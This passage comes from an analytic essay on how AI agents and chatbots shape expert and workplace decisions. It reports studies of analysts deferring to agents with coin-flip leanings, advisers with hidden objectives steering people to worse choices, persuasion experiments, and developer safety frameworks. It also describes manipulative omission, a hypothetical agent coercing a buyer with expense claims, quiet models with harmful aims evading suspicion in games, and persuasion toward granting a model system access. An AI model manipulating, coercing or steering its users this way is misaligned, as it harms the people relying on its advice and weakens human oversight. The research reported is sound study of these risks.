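| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | Farms that volunteered may gain more than those that didn't |
| Weighting | By production, or per farm | One large farm can outweigh many small ones |
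| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | This is what the board acts on |

The choice of weighting alone can reverse the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large farm grows half the cooperative's crop and gains 8 per cent from the service, while ten small farms grow the other half and gain 1 per cent each. Weighted by production, the average gain is 4.5 per cent, above the board's threshold. Weighted per farm, it is about 1.6 per cent, well below it. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the gain in the cooperative's total harvest and the second measures the gain for its typical member.

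For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, adds that the agents were told to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to change position if the evidence contradicted it. The four analytical decisions gave sixteen possible combinations of favoured options, so two analysts with the same data could easily get opposite advice on most decisions.

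Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the common assumption that when an expert works with an agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. All four analytical decisions in the study were ones that this assumption leaves to the expert.

### What 86 per cent means

On those four decisions, the analysts chose the option that the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Without the agent's influence, their choices would have matched the agent's about 50 per cent of the time, whatever they preferred, because a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured. Even if every analyst had preferred yield per hectare, the agent would have favoured it for only about half of them. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* reported that the analysts would have split about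 evenly between the options without the agent's influence, which is a different claim.

The researchers' main estimate is that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose a given option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If no analyst picked an option merely because the agent opposed it, then in 72 of every 100 decisions the analyst would have chosen whichever option the coin made the agent favour. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the coin happened to match it in 14, bringing the total that agreed with the agent to 86.

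Chance can't explain an effect this large. Fifty analysts making four decisions each gives at most 200 choices, and one person's choices aren't independent. But even if we counted each analyst as a single observation, the margin of error would be only about ten points either way.

The agent changed views that analysts already had about weighting or comparison methods, as well as supplying views to analysts who had none. In some cases an analyst had taken a side before the agent presented its case. According to Mediafax, these analysts switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent favoured the other side, and only 6 per cent of the time when it favoured the same side. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 points. However, analysts may not have held their stated views very firmly, and they kept them in two out of five cases where the agent disagreed.

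### The weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence over the fifth decision. When it favoured rolling out the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. The researchers' main model puts the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the agent's preference had no effect. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that a simpler analysis, which did not adjust for the analysts' characteristics, gave p = 0.037, and that both tests are one-sided, counting only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the conventional limit of 0.05. The data are about as compatible with an effect of 34 points as with no effect.

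Some analysts recommended a policy that their own numbers didn't support, such as a roll-out after finding a gain of only 1 per cent. The agent's lean raised the frequency of this by an estimated 23 points, but this estimate is also too uncertain to rely on (p = 0.11).

According to Mediafax, the researchers say the effect was weaker because the recommendation depended more closely on the numerical results and the board's threshold. An analyst who has just estimated a gain of 1.6 per cent can't easily recommend a roll-out to a board that wants at least 3 per cent, whatever the agent favours.

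However, the agent had already influenced the numerical results. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used the leans on the four analytical decisions alone to predict whether each analyst would recommend roll-out or discontinuation, and they were right 82 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61 per cent of the time, so using the leans removed a little over half of the errors. The analysts largely based their recommendations on their estimates, which depended on analytical choices that the randomly assigned leans had mostly determined.

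If that holds up, it is the trial's most important result for organisations. It fits the earlier point that the early stages of a decision are harder to supervise than the final recommendation. A board member at Greenfields could read the report, confirm that the recommendation followed from the estimate, and still not know that a different weighting would have reversed it. But the 82 per cent figure needs more caution than the 86. The researchers had at most 50 recommendations to predict, and TecnoAndroid mentions a third possible answer, an extension, which the prediction leaves out. With sixteen combinations of leans and so few cases, a flexible rule can match a fair number of outcomes by luck.

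### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but 15 per cent mentioned the agent in at least one. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Mediafax, analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as those who hadn't.

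The gap between 77 and 15 per cent is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. Analysts have only so many good reasons to prefer difference-in-differences, so one who had never used the agent would probably give some of the same ones, though near-verbatim wording is harder to explain this way. Leaving the agent out also doesn't amount to hiding it, because people justifying a method normally give the reasons for it without saying where they heard them. Nearly half of the analysts did not feel that the recommendation was more their own, so many of them may have had a fair sense of the agent's contribution.

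People also adopt a view without noticing when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced both groups' valuations equally, even though the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

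According to IT之家, the effect was not reliably smaller for analysts with more research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. But with 50 people, the study could have detected only a large difference between veterans and novices, so experience may still give moderate protection.

These results affect how to read surveys and usage records on who consults models. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Anthropic's count of who made the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions, including which approach to take, has the same limitation. An analyst who asked for difference-in-differences just after reading the agent's case for it could well be counted as the one who decided.

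In the same data, users whom the classifier rated as experts also got more output per instruction, about 3,200 words compared with about 600 for those rated as novices. Longer output can contain more choices that nobody discussed.

### How far the result travels

The trial covered one task, and The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the researchers acknowledge making the agents' leanings stronger than they would otherwise have been. An assistant in ordinary use might set out both options and ask which the analyst preferred, or mention a preference in passing and drop it, and would then presumably have less influence. But the agents had to stay honest and give way to contrary evidence, and a commercial product with a hidden interest would face neither limit.

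The setting probably increased agreement too. Greenfields doesn't exist, so nobody's farm depended on the result. An analyst at a real cooperative might know that the board cares about small members, and so would know how to settle the weighting question before seeing the agent's output. The hospital's buyers have similar knowledge of the wards and suppliers for some purchases, but for others they are in the same position as the Greenfields analysts.

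Both options were defensible every time, so the trial provides no evidence that the analysts' deference led to worse work. Serious errors of method or coding were less common in analyses done with the agent (3 of 50) than in those done without it (6 of 11), and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the 11 people who worked without an agent had chosen to do so and had less experience on average, which could explain both differences.

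The researchers registered their four main estimates, which leaves less room to pick the most impressive analysis afterwards. How much less depends on whether they registered the plan before seeing the data. The timing matters little for the 86 per cent figure, since few reasonable ways of counting would make an effect that large disappear. It matters more for the recommendation, where adjusting for the analysts' characteristics was enough to move the result across the usual significance threshold.

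Anthropic also makes the product it studied. A vendor has an obvious reason to publish that its agent is associated with faster work and fewer errors, and less reason to publish that experts adopt the agent's random preferences, so the second finding deserves somewhat more trust. The random assignment is a better reason to trust it. Until an independent group repeats the trial with another company's agent and a different task, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

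### Whether following a good argument is a failure

The agent made the best honest case it could for a defensible option, and the analyst accepted it. TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. People change their minds every day when colleagues give them good reasons, and refusing to would be a worse habit.

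The objection is right about individual analysts. Suppose an analyst has no view on which of two methods suits the data better, and believes that the agent picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. When the agent favours difference-in-differences, Bayes' rule puts the probability that this is the better method at

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Going along with the agent is then sensible. If the analyst had known that the agent's side was chosen by coin flip, the recommendation alone would have carried no information, and the probability would have stayed at 0.5 until the analyst weighed the arguments. The analysts may therefore have reasoned well from the belief that the recommendation was informative, which the experimenters had made false by choosing the agent's side at random.

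It is also possible that many of them had almost no preference. If two methods are equally good, an analyst who takes the one already on the screen saves time and loses nothing on that step.

The objection doesn't explain the pattern across analysts. Someone who has worked out the strongest case for each option should reach the same conclusion whichever case the agent presents, unless the options are nearly tied. In about 72 of every 100 decisions, the conclusion depended on which case the agent presented. Either most of the choices were close to ties, or most of the analysts stopped after hearing one side. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't say whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along, and the 86 per cent probably includes both, though only going along is deference.

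The distinction matters less to the board of Greenfields, which asked an expert whether to extend a service to every farm and got an answer that depended largely on coin flips. Each step was defensible, and any harm would come from the board not knowing that other defensible steps led to the opposite advice. Turner, who analyses data himself, has a standard that fits this case. Before putting his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. An analyst who had been persuaded could probably do that, but one who had merely gone along probably couldn't.

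### When the advice is wrong

Deference can do harm because people seem to follow models sometimes even when the arguments are poor. Two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest this, though neither used experts at work.

In July, Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi released the results of five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. TecnoAndroid reports that they were far less willing to say they didn't know when AI advice was available. They answered more questions, but their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

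In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 310 participants in the United States, the researchers showed everyone who asked for advice a stored answer, so that slow or failed connections couldn't affect the result. A language model called Step 3.5 Flash had generated these answers. Participants therefore saw the sort of advice a person might get from a chatbot, though the questions seem to have been unusually hard for the model. TecnoAndroid describes the advice as deliberately wrong, which might give the mistaken impression that the researchers wrote it.

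Accuracy on such questions doesn't indicate accuracy in general, because an assistant that is right on most questions would raise overall accuracy. The drop in people's willingness to say "I don't know" is more relevant to organisations. At the hospital, a buyer who admits to not knowing whether B's pumps fit the existing drip stands will ring the ward or open the bid, but has no reason to do either with a fluent answer on the screen. Professional buyers would presumably be more careful than online participants answering six questions, but the small effect of the financial incentives suggests that a moderate stake in the outcome isn't enough to restore the habit of admitting ignorance.

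Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues studied AI advisers designed to steer people towards worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises their experiment, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September. The 233 participants rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was the best under the scenario's conditions. The scenarios were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as dealing with a fight with a friend. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and a third had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics.

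The two advisers with hidden objectives multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly 5 to 8. A fivefold rise in the odds turns a 20 per cent chance into about 56 per cent. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5 per cent of participants called the adviser with only a hidden objective helpful, compared with 87.2 per cent for the neutral adviser. The gap was wider in the financial scenarios, at 86.8 and 97.5 per cent, but most people still didn't notice anything wrong. User satisfaction would therefore probably be a poor way for an organisation to detect a bad assistant.

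These experiments and the Greenfields trial partly support each other. People moved a long way towards a model's view whether it was defensible, accidentally wrong or deliberately made wrong. But the participants and the stakes also differed, so the similar results don't establish that the Greenfields analysts would have accepted a bad argument. They work in causal inference and know how to catch flaws such as a bad comparison method. Testing whether they would accept one would take a new experiment that gives the same experts good and bad arguments on the same decisions and measures how much their agreement falls.

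### What ordinary conversations reveal

Laboratory tasks show every participant a recommendation, which may exaggerate how often people defer in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, using an automated, privacy-preserving method. It looked for signs of disempowerment, such as conversations that could seriously distort a user's picture of reality.

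The researchers estimate that severe potential for distorting reality was rare, occurring in roughly one conversation in 1,300, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Signs that a user was severely vulnerable were more common, at about one conversation in 300, and were associated with a greater potential for disempowerment. The researchers found actual disempowerment less often than the potential for it. Software development made up around 40 per cent of use and posed minimal risk, while high-risk subjects made up a smaller share.

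The figures of one in 1,300 and 86 per cent can both be right because they measure different things. The conversation study covered serious harm that is visible in a transcript. Applied to a Greenfields session, its method would probably have found a professional and a helpful agent sensibly discussing weighting. The trial's researchers could detect the influence only because they had randomly assigned analysts to hear one case or the other and could compare the two groups. A transcript contains no such comparison, so a reader can see at most that the person agreed. Tellingly, the conversation study found the least risk in the area that includes writing code with an agent, the work most like the trial.

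The study is good evidence that chatbots do not routinely make their users lose touch with reality. It provides hardly any evidence about ordinary deference, in which a competent person takes a reasonable suggestion. It also covered consumer use, not conversations within companies, where people have colleagues to consult but often less freedom to ignore the tool.

### The leverage formula with a measured value

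The formula for leverage, N × c × d × (1 − r), used an invented value of 0.2 for d, the output's effect on the choice. The trial supplies a measured one. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time where chance would give 50, so d is 0.36. With the hospital's other numbers unchanged,

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.75 = 135,

so 135 decisions a year would come out differently, in place of 75.

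The 72-point estimate compares an agent that favours an option with one that favours the alternative. It therefore applies to a hospital that replaces an assistant favouring B with one favouring D, but not here, where the formula compares the hospital with and without its assistant. Using 0.72 in the formula, and keeping the other assumptions the same, the replacement would move 270 purchases a year from B to D without any change in the bids.

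The final recommendation gives a much lower d. Half the difference between 54 and 36 per cent is 9 points, so d is 0.09, which yields about 34 changed decisions. Choosing a supplier resembles the final recommendation because prices and a budget constrain the buyer, and it resembles the analytical decisions because nobody has set a threshold that settles the choice. The invented value of 0.2 falls between the two measured values by coincidence, which doesn't confirm it.

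None of these totals is a forecast, because N, c and r are still invented and d comes from individuals who worked for about an hour on a fictional problem with an agent instructed to take sides. A hospital's assistant may have no consistent preference between B and D on most purchases, in which case its advice would favour neither supplier over the year, even if buyers deferred to it completely. The factors may also depend on each other. Buyers who defer most readily may be the ones who consult the assistant most, which would raise the total above what the averages suggest. r is probably lower when both options are defensible, since reviewers then have no mistake to find. If r fell from 0.25 to 0.05, the total of 135 would rise to 171.

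## Persuasion: what evaluations measure and what they say about decisions at work

The Greenfields trial could not distinguish analysts whom the agent persuaded from analysts who just went along with it. Experiments on persuasion are better at this, because researchers record what people think before and after a model argues with them. Most of these experiments concern politics, charity or personal finance, and in nearly all of them the researchers instructed the model to persuade. The results are therefore good evidence of how much a model can shift people's views when told to, but weaker evidence of how much an assistant influences a buyer who has asked it for a neutral comparison.

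### A truthful memo for a tired executive

Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant reasons, such as the fact that Supplier B's pumps fail half as often as D's, and lets the person weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgment, for example by inventing a deadline. Coercion attaches a penalty to refusing, so it can work without changing anyone's mind about the merits. At the hospital group, an agent that threatened to reveal a buyer's expense claims unless B got the order would be coercing the buyer, who could know every fact about the pumps and still give in.

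Other cases are harder to sort. Suppose a finance director has eleven papers to sign at seven in the evening. The assistant's memo on the pumps gives four true reasons for choosing B and leaves out B's poor repair record. The memo isn't coercion, since it contains no threat, and a fact-checker would find no false statement in it.

If the director would still choose B after learning about the repairs, the four reasons persuaded her and the omission made no difference; otherwise, her choice depended on what she didn't know. That dependence isn't enough to make the omission manipulative, since advocates routinely leave out unfavourable facts. B's sales brochure leaves out the repair record too, but few people would call an honest brochure manipulative, because the director knows who wrote it and discounts it accordingly.

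The kind of document she reasonably thinks she is reading therefore matters too. The memo is advocacy if it is headed "The case for Supplier B", but if the same text is headed "Comparison of bids", she will sensibly assume that there is nothing to report about repairs, and the memo persuades her because she assumes this. The adviser in the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion, who mentioned a ruinous cost in only some summaries, could exploit a manager in the same way.

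The director's tiredness makes the omission more effective, but it doesn't settle the matter either. An assistant that writes the same memo for everybody isn't exploiting fatigue in particular, but one that started sending such memos in the evening because directors approve more of them then would be, whether or not we think software has intentions.

I would call the memo manipulative if the omission changes the choice and the reader had good reason to expect balance. The text alone doesn't show whether either condition holds. To test whether the omission changes the choice, an evaluator would have to give some directors the missing fact and compare their choices with those of the others. Most experiments don't do this, and measure persuasion as a whole without separating the rational part from the manipulative part.

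### From attitudes to decisions

In the most common kind of evaluation, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a model, then rate their agreement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

The same average shift in attitudes can change many decisions or none. Suppose five managers rate their support for B at 20, 35, 42, 47 and 70, and each votes for B if their rating is above 50. Only one manager votes for B. If a conversation adds 10 points to every rating, three managers vote for B and the committee's decision changes. If the first four ratings had all been below 40, the same shift would have changed no votes. Attitude experiments are therefore most informative about close decisions, where a small shift can change the outcome.

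*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used this design with 76,977 adults in Britain, 707 political issues and 19 models. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average effect was 9.4 points.

Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect. At the hospital, the buyer who spends ten minutes questioning the assistant encounters the more persuasive format, while the committee only reads a memo.

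The researchers also found that tailoring arguments to individuals, which many people fear, added only 0.4 points to models' persuasive effect on average. Using ten times as much computing power in training added 1.6 points. Developers' later training mattered more, as two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

In another method, the researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies and the second model picked the most promising. This made the open models, whose weights anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive. One that was small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a person or group with little money could probably build a persuasive assistant.

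### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

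Many of those claims were wrong. Another model, whose ratings the researchers checked against those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of about 467,000 claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were rated accurate when it was instructed to supply facts, and 78 per cent under the other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. A participant would therefore have met between six and seven inaccurate claims in a conversation with one of these combinations, and about one in an average conversation.

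The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence that the errors were a by-product is that, for a given total number of claims, a higher number of false ones was not associated with more persuasion.

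Which explanation is right hardly matters to an organisation. A developer who trains an assistant to persuade people may get one that makes more claims and checks them less well, even if nobody asked for falsehoods. A reviewer who judges memos by how much evidence they contain would then prefer the less reliable ones.

### Debaters and canvassers

Some researchers give people and models the same persuasion task, because a model can move people 10 points and still do no better than a good human advocate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 people, who had 18,978 text conversations with a human persuader or an AI without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper first appeared in June 2026 under a slightly different title, and the researchers have since added a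 follow-up survey.

The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
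| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. When the debaters are compared only with the AI's results from the same experiment, coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own scores improved so little that the change could be due to chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

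The models' lead came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to human length and pace, their estimated lead over coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they carry more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But their figures imply that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, and they were still as persuasive as the slowed AI. Debaters apparently persuaded more per claim, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

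Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is close to the hard case of the memo, since a rapid stream of claims can persuade partly because the listener has no time to check them, even if each claim is an ordinary reason.

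An assistant's speed should matter less against a colleague who has prepared. The researchers stopped participants from pasting in text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders compared with settings where people can use prepared answers. A hospital engineer who opposes B can write three pages the night before. But the engineer will need longer to answer an assistant's memo than the assistant needed to write it. If the memo contains 37 claims and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about three hours.

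The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants from the attitude experiments again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is reassuring for politics, where months may pass between a conversation and an election, but less so for purchasing, because a director who signs a three-year contract on the day of the conversation is still bound by it long after the effect has faded.

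### Choices with money attached

People can tell a researcher they agree with something and then do nothing about it. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

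Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. The AI's effect was thus three times as large, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 12 pence. The difference between the two effects, about 15 pence, is much more certain. The researchers had told the AI to use a strategy that earlier work had found effective, and the canvassers had to type. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

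A donation has no right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a working paper from the University of Bayreuth, tested advice on a choice that does. Participants decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund each period, and then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same imaginary index. Each provider charged an order commission β on every purchase and took a share α of the final value as a management fee. Someone who invests x each period ends up with

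(x − β)(1 − α) × G,

where G depends only on how the index moves. G is the same for both providers, so the one with the larger (x − β)(1 − α) pays more in every possible future. Economists say that such an option dominates the other, and no taste for risk can justify choosing the dominated one.

In an example with invented fees, provider A charges a commission of 1 and a management fee of 5 per cent, while provider B charges 4 and 2 per cent. A is better for someone investing 50 each period, because it leaves 49 × 0.95 = 46.55 after fees, compared with 46 × 0.98 = 45.08 for B. B is better for someone investing 200, because it leaves 192.08, compared with 189.05 for A. The two are equal at 99. Once the amount is fixed, there is only one sensible choice, even though it looks like a trade-off between two fees.

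The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, promoted a provider chosen at random. Compared with the group that had no advice, the share of participants who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one.

In another version, the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's own and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. A participant who played the bank earned a bonus if the investor picked the promoted provider. The disclosure made no detectable difference. Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment on sponsored products in which disclosure did not significantly weaken a chatbot's influence. An organisation therefore has little reason to expect much protection from a label such as "this assistant comes from a supplier".

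The bank's chatbot influenced people's choices more than human advisers working for a commission did. It raised correct choices by 9.9 points more than the advisers when promoting the better fund, and lowered them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Participants who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect without matching it, but the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

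This is the most useful persuasion experiment for the argument about organisations, because the choice was binary, the money was real and the harm is beyond dispute. In the leverage formula, d is the effect of the output on the choice. For the chatbot that promoted the worse fund, d would be about 0.29, close to the 0.36 from the analytical decisions in the Greenfields trial, where neither option was a mistake.

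I still expect a smaller number in a purchasing department. Finding the correct answer in Bayreuth's task takes a minute with a spreadsheet, and a department that buys pumps every year probably has one. A buyer can also ask colleagues. But neither the spreadsheet nor the colleagues will help much with a cost that nobody has thought to include.

### Tests without human subjects

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also let models play against each other. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who know each other and pick a victim each night. Each day, all surviving players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. Before the games, a questionnaire placed each model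 on a scale from persuasive (assertive) to compliant (accommodating).

The more compliant models won between 54 and 57 per cent of their games, compared with 40 to 51 per cent for the more assertive ones. Compliant models also did better as werewolves, winning 45 per cent of games in two arrangements, while assertive models won 10 per cent in two others. The researchers suggest that an agreeable player attracts less suspicion, and that safety tests which look for pushy behaviour could miss a quiet model with a harmful aim.

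The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each model played 72 games with random roles, so chance could easily move a win rate by 10 percentage points, and each of the fixed arrangements had only 20 games. The questionnaire measured a style of answering rather than skill at changing minds. Another 20 games included a human player and had results in a similar direction, but that is far too few to establish how people respond. Games between models are better for finding strategies worth testing on people than for estimating how often those strategies work.

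Some kinds of persuasion are too dangerous to test on people, such as recruitment for a terrorist group. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether a model tries to persuade. In the paper's Attempt to Persuade Eval, built at the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a simulated user, and a separate model judges whether its messages contain a persuasive attempt. The simulated user's reaction doesn't count, because the researchers don't trust simulations to show how human beliefs change.

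The test has 600 topics in six groups, ranging from the claim that cake is better than pie to encouragement to kidnap people. Many models attempted persuasion on harmful topics. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in around 30 per cent of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused only 10 to 40 per cent of clearly harmful topics, and almost never refused after the researchers fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards. Google responded to the findings, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics less often, by more than 50 points. These models are now old, and the change in Gemini is a reason not to assume that the figures describe current models.

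One of the six groups is about undermining control, with examples such as persuading someone to grant the model full access to a computer system, which is a realistic request in a company. Most advice at work, however, is about subjects as harmless as the cake, such as which supplier to choose, and every model complied when the subject was harmless. Training models to refuse dangerous persuasion is worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from making a one-sided case for a supplier.

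### How developers treat the risk

OpenAI once counted persuasion among the most serious dangers of its models. It uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the beta version, OpenAI rated risk from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. In 2024, GPT-4o scored low in the first three and "borderline medium" for persuasion, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*.

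The rating had little practical meaning. A critic's post, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, said medium thresholds didn't matter at all. OpenAI later dropped the terms "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work. The rating also applied to a product that kept changing. The 3.5-point difference between versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* study arose between August 2024 and March 2025, while users saw the same name.

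In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
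- The harm is immediate once it happens, or nobody can put it right.

OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would address the rest through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The experiments published since then partly undermine that decision and partly support it. They make it hard to argue that tests can't measure persuasion, and a model that can argue indefinitely and beat champion debaters for a few pence is arguably new. The follow-up survey supports OpenAI, because an effect that mostly disappears within ten months is neither an immediate harm nor an irreparable one, and none of the experiments shows harm on the scale that OpenAI requires.

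Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, its label for risks it studies but does not yet track. He thinks it is a mistake to defend only against dangers we can describe in detail beforehand. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested more mildly in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or deal with it elsewhere.

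Mowshowitz is right about the label, but OpenAI's categories still cover some of the same risks. Its research category on long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving access or information, and another covers models that deceive their overseers. OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as a danger in its own right. The remaining policies concentrate on politics, so advice on what a company should buy was never likely to be a priority.

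In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It brings back harmful manipulation as a key risk, beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company is also rewriting that framework, but because of the cyber capability of its Astra model.

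Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). Such levels are points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The definition of the new level, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, 17 April 2026) still places manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and addresses misalignment separately.

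That placement makes sense for a propagandist who uses a model to persuade the public. It fits an organisation less well, because the buyer at the hospital isn't misusing anything, and it's possible that nobody else is either. A single purchase of pumps also presumably wouldn't count as high stakes.

Google's tests are more relevant to decisions at work than its definition is. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study that measures efficacy (whether a model succeeds in changing minds) and propensity (how readily it resorts to manipulation). Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model with explicit steering or a model with non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes and behaviour and debrief participants. The non-explicit condition matters most for work, since few companies would order their assistant to manipulate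 staff.

### What carries over to an organisation

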